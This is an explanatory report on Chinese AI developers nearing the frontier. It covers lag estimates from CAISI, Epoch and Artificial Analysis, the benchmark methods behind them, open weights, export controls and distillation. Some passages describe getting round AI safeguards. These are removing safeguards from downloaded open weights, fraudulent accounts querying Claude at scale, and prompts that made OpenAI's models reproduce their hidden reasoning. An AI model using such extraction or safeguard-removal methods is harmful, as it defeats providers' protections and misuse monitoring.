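# Chinese AI developers near the frontier and what this changes for US-centred safety analysis

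## The Chinese developers and the assumptions they put in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Until 2025 almost all of them came from three US companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and writing about the dangers of AI mostly focused on those companies. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and other Chinese developers have since done the same. The strongest Chinese models now trail the best public US models by some months, and most are available for anyone to download.

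Developers release models as either closed or open-weight. A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or a provider the developer has licensed, so the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off users. For an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers, often more than a trillion, that are set in training and determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards (the refusals and filters that stop it from helping with harmful requests), and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

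The size of the largest of these models limits who can run them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) puts the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 1.56 terabytes, far too much for a home computer. He found seven companies already renting out access to the model on the day the weights were released. Open weights can also come with conditions. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially.

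Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and the US company Nvidia designs the best of them, which gives the US government leverage. US export controls restrict which countries and buyers can purchase or access advanced chips, and the rules aimed at China's AI industry date from October 2022. TMTPost's *Edge AI Daily 早报（11月19日）*, a briefing from a Chinese technology outlet, reported in November 2026 that the controls now covered remote computing in third countries and that Nvidia had stopped selling its H200 chip. The Shanghai developer MiniMax titled the announcement of its newest model *The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints*.

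In distillation, a developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. AI companies everywhere do some of this. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of doing it to US models on a large scale, and that Beijing rejects the accusation.

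### Who the developers are

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, whose profits paid for its early work. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, hardly anyone outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before its model R1, and the shock then wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The company is now seeking outside money. By September 2026 it had reportedly hired underwriters for a Shanghai listing, with a funding round that valued it at about $74 billion, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*. A month later Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, cited press reports that it was raising at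 least $12 billion from backers including the internet company Tencent.

The Qwen team has no such worries about funding because it belongs to Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), says Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in November 2024, when Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ, two months before R1. Alibaba has since alternated between closed and open weights for its top models. It kept its top model closed in May 2026, chose to open the next one, Qwen 3.8 Max, in July, and closed the one after that in November, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article on the May model, attributed the closed weights to a wish for revenue and noted that Alibaba continued to publish its smaller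 models. Willison passes on a guess by the analyst Ben Thompson that the July reversal was a response to a speech in which Xi Jinping had encouraged open source.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, when its annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent (Fortune, 2026). Specialists took notice of Moonshot in November 2025, when it released Kimi K2 Thinking, but few people used that model. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own first month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the Moonshot model that moved financial markets.

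Z.ai, known as Zhipu for most of its history, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Venture investors and several city governments funded it before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its models are called GLM. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to reach the top three worldwide on a major benchmark. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) compared the attention it drew with DeepSeek's.

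ByteDance, which owns TikTok, funds its AI work from its own business, and its chatbot Doubao has a very large number of users in China. Abroad, it became known in AI for its video generator, Seedance. A Seedance clip of a fight between fake versions of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise spread widely in early 2026. ByteDance paused Seedance's worldwide release after film studios threatened to sue.

These five are a selection from the dozens of Chinese companies that, by Gul's count, build competitive models. He counts three companies in the United States that compete at the frontier. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but he ranks them among the smaller players in China. Some of the others come from unexpected industries, such as the food delivery company Meituan. It trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. By the end of that month,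 the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The companies also have financial ties to one another. Tencent has invested in Moonshot and is backing DeepSeek, and it competes with both through its own Hy models.

### Releases from R1 to MiniMax M4

| Model | Developer | First available | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | same day |
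| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | same day |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | same month |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | early December 2026 | planned within weeks |

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading US models. The agency also concluded from it that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's own frontier. Releases in April 2026 supported this conclusion. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) records that two other Chinese open-weight models, from Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi, came out within days of the long-awaited DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored slightly higher.

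Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Three months later, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The index combines results from about ten tests into a single score.

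At the start of December 2026, MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are tied as the strongest Chinese model. M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro both score 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). M4 is better at programming across a whole code base, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, but on an earlier version of the index, so the lower score doesn't show that the model got worse. MiniMax's head of developer relations would not promise that even the next version, M4.1, would beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro can be downloaded so far. Its weights were released on 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights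 within weeks, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

The last column of the table hints at a change in practice. DeepSeek and Moonshot released the weights of their 2025 models on the day they announced them. In 2026 the wait grew to three days for GLM-5.2 and to eleven and twelve days for the two later Kimi models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November and has set no date for releasing its weights. Willison notes that the company has promised them after what it calls "necessary safety hardening". Qwen4-Max is closed altogether, so the categories "Chinese" and "open-weight" overlap a little less than they did a year ago. These are only a few releases from a few companies, and commercial motives would explain the delays just as well as caution would.

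### US-centred safety analysis and four of its assumptions

US-centred safety analysis here means forecasts, policy proposals and company strategies that assume the choices of a few US developers and the US government will decide whether advanced AI turns out safely. They treat China mainly as a reason to hurry or a rival to hold back. Four assumptions recur in this work.

1. The US lead is long enough to spend on safety. A lead is the time a leading developer could lose before a rival caught up; seen from behind, the same gap is the lag, the months between a US model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model matching it. With a lead of a year or two, a US company that found a dangerous flaw could stop, repair it and still be in front.

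2. Rules on US companies cover the dangerous systems. If every model capable of serious harm comes from a company under US jurisdiction, then testing, reporting or licensing rules for those companies are enough.

3. The rival is a mirror image. On this view China is in a symmetric race with the United States, a competition in which both sides have similar abilities, aims, information and options, so that an analyst can work out what Beijing will do by asking what Washington would do in its place.

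4. Coordination with China is either unnecessary or hopeless. It is unnecessary if the United States is far enough ahead to settle matters alone. It is hopeless if neither government would give up an advantage, or if verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping its word, cannot work.

Few people held all four assumptions in so bare a form, but *Situational Awareness*, the text that comes closest, was also among the most widely read. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay in June 2024 and predicted AI systems far beyond human ability within the decade. He quantified the first assumption, arguing that a two-year lead over China would leave room to slow down at the critical moment and work on keeping the systems under control, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He therefore favoured building up the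 lead now and using part of it later to slow down.

Much of the essay's practical advice concerned security at US laboratories. Aschenbrenner thought that China could catch up by stealing American algorithms and model weights and by building power plants and data centres faster, and he expected the Chinese state to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what was at stake. He predicted that the United States would respond with a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. This is close to the third assumption, that both states see the same prize and mobilise for it, although he credited China with an edge in construction. His argument also contains both halves of the fourth assumption, that agreement is out of reach during the race and available on the winner's terms afterwards. He dismissed the hope of a safety treaty as fanciful while the race remained open,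 because a government convinced of the danger would be equally convinced of the military advantage. He thought the time to offer China a deal would come when an American victory was no longer in doubt.

Others disagreed at the time. The United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and some researchers in both countries were already arguing for joint work on safety.

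The second assumption is clearest in law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model then public had used, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The order drew on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct US industry. It dealt with foreign developers mainly as customers, telling the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreigners who rented their machines for very large training runs. A Chinese company that trained a model on its own chips and posted the weights online fell outside both provisions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

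## How far behind the best Chinese models are

Evaluating the assumption that a US lead gives time for safety work requires an estimate of that lead in months. Estimates published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to eight months. Differences between the models explain part of this range, but more of it comes from how people define the gap and which tests they use.

### Months and points

The lag at a given capability level is the time from when a US model first reaches that level to when a Chinese model first does.

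The research group Epoch AI has a procedure for calculating the lag on any given day. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. For a given day, it takes the best Chinese model's score, finds the last day on which the leading US model was no better, and counts the time since then. Scores within one point count as equal.

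Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day and falls only when a stronger Chinese model comes out. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's list was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.6. The leading US model had passed that score on 11 December 2025, so the lag was seven months. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. The leading US model had passed that score on 5 March, so the lag fell to 4.4 months.

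These estimates look backwards. A US company that wants to know how long it could stop work before a rival caught up needs the forward-looking gap, which is the time a Chinese developer will take to reach today's best US level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates both. Looking back from July, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Looking forward, the forecast is that Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic put into limited release in April 2026, in March 2027. The forward gap is therefore 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. Most published estimates use the backward gap because the forward one is a forecast and will be wrong if the trends change.

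Converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap in scores over the same period was 8 points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress. But from October 2025 to April 2026 it rose by 11.4 points in six and a half months, and at that rate 8 points is only about four and a half months. If the frontier speeds up, a Chinese developer can therefore fall further behind in points while its lag in months stays the same.

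### CAISI's method and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it trailed the US frontier by about eight months. CAISI based the estimate on Item Response Theory, a technique psychologists developed for exams. It treats AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together.

CAISI starts with a grid of results that covers 35 models and the tasks of 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

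p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, a model's chance of solving a task is one half. The chance approaches 1 for tasks well below the model's ability and 0 for tasks well above it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the grid, giving equal weight to each of five domains (cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then plots the abilities against release dates, draws a trend line through each country's leading models and compares when the two countries reached the same level of ability.

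Under this formula, the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). If we divide one model's odds on a task by another's, the difficulty cancels and the ratio depends only on the two abilities, so a single number describes the gap between the models on every task. CAISI states abilities in points, scaled so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by 10.

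V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. But on a task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time. The two models would score nearly the same on a test made up of such tasks, and several of CAISI's benchmarks are like this.

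| Benchmark | Availability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | public | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | public | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | public | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | held out | 46% | no result | 79% |
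| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | held out | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| Estimated ability, in points | | 800 | 749 | 1260 |

V4 matches or nearly matches GPT-5.5 on school mathematics but is far behind it on the two tests whose tasks CAISI or the test's owner keeps private. CAISI judged V4 similar overall to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 closer to the frontier. CAISI calculated that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both around two months old at the time. In its technical paper, DeepSeek estimated a larger gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Estimates of how far V4 trails the frontier therefore range from two to eight months.

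### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two months later the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

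The change from eight months to six does not mean that Chinese models caught up by two months. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two percentage points of each other on every software, science and mathematics benchmark that CAISI ran on both, though GLM-5.2 did better on cyber tasks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also cover four domains instead of the five in the V4 evaluation, leaving out abstract reasoning, which was among V4's weakest.

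Kimi K3 did much better than either. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). It came second on AA-Briefcase, an office-work test in which models produce spreadsheets and other documents from thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis keeps that test entirely private, so Moonshot could not have trained on its tasks. K3 also ranked first for web page design on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*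 put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

In advanced mathematics, however, K3 was far behind. It solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, while some US models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The joint test by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covered only cyber tasks, and K3 was well behind on those too (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

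The estimate of how far K3 was behind therefore depends on the mix of tests. scaling01 found that K3 trailed the US frontier by about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch index. The 4.4-month figure counts from the release of the next US model above K3, and the 5.3-month figure from the release of the next US model below it. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. scaling01 regards it as a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. The Epoch index covers more kinds of test, including FrontierMath, and sets the weights statistically. The Epoch figure seems the better guide for safety analysts, who worry about what a model could do at the limit of its ability, though the Artificial Analysis figure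 may well be more useful to a company deciding which model to buy.

Five months also fits the longer record. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the 14-month-old GPT-4. Epoch's average stops at about the end of 2025, before the releases that attracted the most attention. The newsletter writer thezvi observed in *On Kimi K3* that K3's early, unofficial Epoch score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. K3 was a large step for Moonshot, but it came roughly when one would have expected a Chinese model of that quality.

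Epoch's estimates of a four-month lag for open-weight models and a seven-month lag for Chinese models are compatible, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights. The seven-month figure is an average over three years, while the four-month figure covers only the first part of 2026. The two categories also overlapped less in the past. In July 2024 the best open-weight model was an American one, Meta's Llama 3.1, which equalled the best closed models of the day on the Epoch index.

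### Percentages

The smallest widely circulated figure for the gap between the best US and Chinese models is 2.7%, as of March, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which described the gap as having "effectively closed". Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that this was the lead of Claude Opus 4.6, with a rating of 1,503, over ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0.

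These are Arena ratings, which work like chess ratings in that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by 10. At ratings this high, a 2.7% difference is about 39 points, which gives odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to 1. A voter who saw answers from both models would therefore prefer the American one about 56% of the time.

The percentage has no meaning, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though voters' preferences hadn't changed. The rating also measures which answer people like better, often on everyday questions that both models can handle, so a model that is months ahead on hard problems may win only slightly more votes. On Stanford's measure, the gap had widened since February 2025, when DeepSeek R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, or about 6 points, which implies a nearly even split of votes.

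Bloomberg Intelligence also measures the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives 9% for May and 6% for June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports 3% by October, following the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the tests stayed the same, the downward trend is informative, but the size of the gap is not, because it depends on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, V4 matches GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and trails it by 44% on PortBench, so an analyst could get very different percentages by choosing different tests. Scores on a fixed test also converge near the maximum as models improve, so the percentage falls even if the lag in months does not.

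### Contamination, self-reported scores and token budgets

Public tests can also overstate a model's ability. Their questions circulate online and can end up in the model's training data (contamination), or a developer can tune the model to a well-known test without copying its answers. Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do more of this tuning. If so, its index would understate how far those models trail closed ones.

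Contamination may explain part of V4's fall from 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on the private PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, falls by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may be harder in a way that separates large differences in ability from small ones. Kimi K3's second place on the private AA-Briefcase also counts against the idea that Chinese models' scores collapse whenever a test is private. The safest reading is that private tests show a larger gap than public ones, and that contamination explains an unknown share of the difference.

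Developers also choose which of their own results to publish. Moonshot published 35 benchmarks for K3 at launch. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35. The list included very little mathematics and no cyber, biology or chemistry tests.

The conditions of testing differ too. According to footnotes in Moonshot's model card, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, K3 often ran in Kimi Code, Moonshot's own harness (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task), while the US models ran in other harnesses. This seems to make little difference, since K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in a neutral harness on one coding test. Fable 5's safeguards distort the comparison more. They divert some requests to a fallback, and Moonshot noted that this happened on 35% of the tasks in one coding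 test and may have lowered the score. CAISI avoids the problem by testing US models with those outer safeguards switched off.

Token budgets also affect scores. A token is a piece of text, about a word or less, and a reasoning model usually does better the more tokens it may use. CAISI allowed each model a million tokens per task on PortBench and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, weighting different kinds of token differently. It acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of this limit. A fixed limit hurts a model more if it needs more tokens to reach an answer. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase, and it might not have come second under a tight budget.

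Finally, the people measuring the gap have interests of their own. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls. Moonshot and Z.ai are raising money. State-run China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, where Z.ai began, as putting the gap at two to three months. The estimates differ in the direction one would expect from these interests, though that doesn't make any of them wrong.

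### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's estimate of eight months became the reference point for the debate, and it's open to several objections.

One concern is the statistical model behind CAISI's estimate. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) warns that AI benchmark data often differ from the data such methods were designed for. Exam boards have results from thousands of independent students, whereas CAISI has 35 AI models, many of them successive versions from the same few companies. CAISI's formula also assumes that all tasks distinguish strong models from weak ones equally well, and that a single ability explains success on every task. Kimi K3 fits the second assumption badly, since it ranks first in web design but is far behind in advanced mathematics. CAISI replies that it chose the simplest variant because it predicts results well, and it publishes the score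 on each benchmark so readers can see the unevenness.

The selection and weighting of tests is another weak point. Of the nine benchmarks CAISI ran on V4, only ARC-AGI-2 tested abstract reasoning. Because each domain had equal weight, that test counted as much as all three mathematics contests together, and V4 did badly on it. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand. This rules out cherry-picking, but the suite could still happen to favour American models. Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench, which is kept private to prevent contamination.

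DeepSeek's V4 has open weights, so CAISI ran it on its own servers, where a mistake in the settings would have lowered its scores. To check for this, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. That is good evidence that the model was working properly, but it's weaker evidence about the agent tests, because GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions and agent scores also depend on the harness and the token budget. For GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced two of the developer's results and also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

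The strongest support for the government agency's V4 result comes from Epoch AI, a private research group that also matched V4 to GPT-5. Epoch uses a different collection of tests and a related but more flexible formula, which also estimates how sharply each benchmark's scores respond to ability (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). Epoch scores V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0, which count as equal under its own rule.

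They would still get different lags, because they count from different dates. V4 was eight and a half months behind if the count starts at GPT-5's release. Epoch counts from the day the US frontier moved more than a point above V4's level, which gives six and a half months. Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scored higher on Epoch's index, at 151.0, and had a lag of five months. The two models' scores are well within each other's margins of error, so a difference of a month or two means very little in any of these estimates.

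### Models that US companies hold back

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and most use only those on public sale, so they measure the gap between the two countries' best products. The gap between their best models overall is probably larger, because US companies have begun to hold back strong models.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case. Anthropic's staff had a version of it from 24 February 2026, and a limited release followed on 7 April. scaling01 used Anthropic's published measurements to estimate the model's Epoch score at 161 (range 158 to 166). No publicly available model reached that level until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. So for about two months, comparisons of public models missed a capability that a US company already had. The true difference could be smaller, since the version staff used in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic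 later described.

Holding models back lengthens the real lag only to the extent that US developers do it for longer than Chinese developers. Chinese developers must also finish and test a model before releasing it, and outsiders know little about how long that takes. But scaling01 argues that US companies test for safety much more thoroughly, which might add a month, and that legal uncertainty about models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities had made OpenAI and Anthropic delay their best ones. On this view, K3 caught up with products whose successors had presumably already finished training. Neither CAISI nor the public can verify a lead that consists of unreleased models.

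### The gap in December 2026

The figures most favourable to China, Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% and Zhang's two to three months, date from early October or earlier. US companies released stronger models in October and November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4 have come out in China. Any estimate of the current lag has to rely on the older scores.

The best Chinese models are now at most nine months behind on the Epoch index. That would be the lag if no Chinese developer had improved on Kimi K3 since July, because the US frontier passed K3's level on 5 March 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than K3, so the true figure is lower. By scaling01's estimate, Moonshot's models gain 13.8 points a year. At that pace, K3.1 Pro would have had about 161 points at its release on 23 October. The US frontier passed that level on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, so K3.1 Pro would have been four and a half months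 behind at release and about six months behind in early December. The trend lines that scaling01 fitted in July also gave a lag of six months.

The best Chinese models are now roughly six months behind the best public US models in general ability, though the evidence is consistent with a lag of anywhere from four to nine months. The lag is shorter for web design and office work and longer for advanced mathematics. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that UK AISI put two open-weight Chinese models from the spring four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If US companies are again using unreleased models internally, the gap between the two countries' best systems is larger, by two months if the Mythos case is typical. The gap may also be growing. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to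 nine months.

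## Whether Chinese capability depends on US models and chips

A Chinese developer could be about six months behind US companies for either of two reasons. It may be doing much the same research and finishing it later, in which case its capability is independent and it could reach today's US level even if every US company closed tomorrow. Or it may depend on something from the US, such as a stronger model's answers or American chips, in which case it would slow down if the supply stopped.

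It also matters whether Chinese developers depend on US models or US chips. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped building stronger models, a developer that learns from their models' answers would eventually run out of new material, but one that needs only Nvidia's chips would carry on, since Nvidia would still have chips to sell, and probably more to spare.

### What distillation transfers

A developer that distils another company's model starts with a model it has already trained on trillions of words. Working methods carry over best from the stronger model's answers: how to break a programming job into steps, when to use a tool, and how to notice a mistake and go back. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as legitimate in itself, since AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

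A model learns more from a stronger model when it sees more of that model's work. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were nearly as good as the original, but the models hardly improved on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it used its own R1 as the teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's full written reasoning. That model solved 72.6% of the problems in a US school mathematics contest. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size without a teacher, by rewarding it for correct answers to practice problems, and that model solved 47%.

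A developer that trains a model on another model's outputs learns more from the written reasoning than from the final answers, and OpenAI hides that reasoning from customers. The outputs don't show how the original's developer designed it or kept thousands of chips working together for months. The new model also can't learn from answers that the original refuses to give. Anthropic says the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

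### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which are not sold in China. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Exposes 16M Query Theft Campaign by Chinese AI Labs*, Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek prompted Claude to set out its reasoning step by step, so its exchanges may have been more useful than their number suggests.

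The US government made its own accusations in July, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable and had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls. The government said those chips were in Thailand.

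Anthropic's figures were much larger by September, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to CyberScoop, it now named seven Chinese developers, with Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai among the additions. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) puts Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At the peak, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million a day, or more than 800 each. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek instead passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. This traffic is presumably harder to distinguish from ordinary use because it comes from real users with real questions.

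OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company had found people trying, from the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. They had found ways to prompt the models to reproduce that reasoning, but had not broken OpenAI's encryption or reached any stored conversations. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts involved to Moonshot.

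Beijing rejects the accusation of large-scale distillation. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment on Anthropic's September figures, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately answered Reuters' questions in November. DeepSeek has replied more specifically, but only about R1. It told the referees of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that the model had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some containing text written by OpenAI's models.

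### What outsiders can confirm

Outsiders can check very little of this. The logs that could settle the matter belong to the accusing companies, which compete with the companies they accuse. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, but they contain no record of the text the model was trained on. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

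The best corroboration comes from a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who told Reuters in November that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (summarised in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The source is anonymous, and Moonshot could use American obstruction to excuse a late product. But the source also admitted that the company distils US models, which doesn't help Moonshot abroad, and this makes the account more credible.

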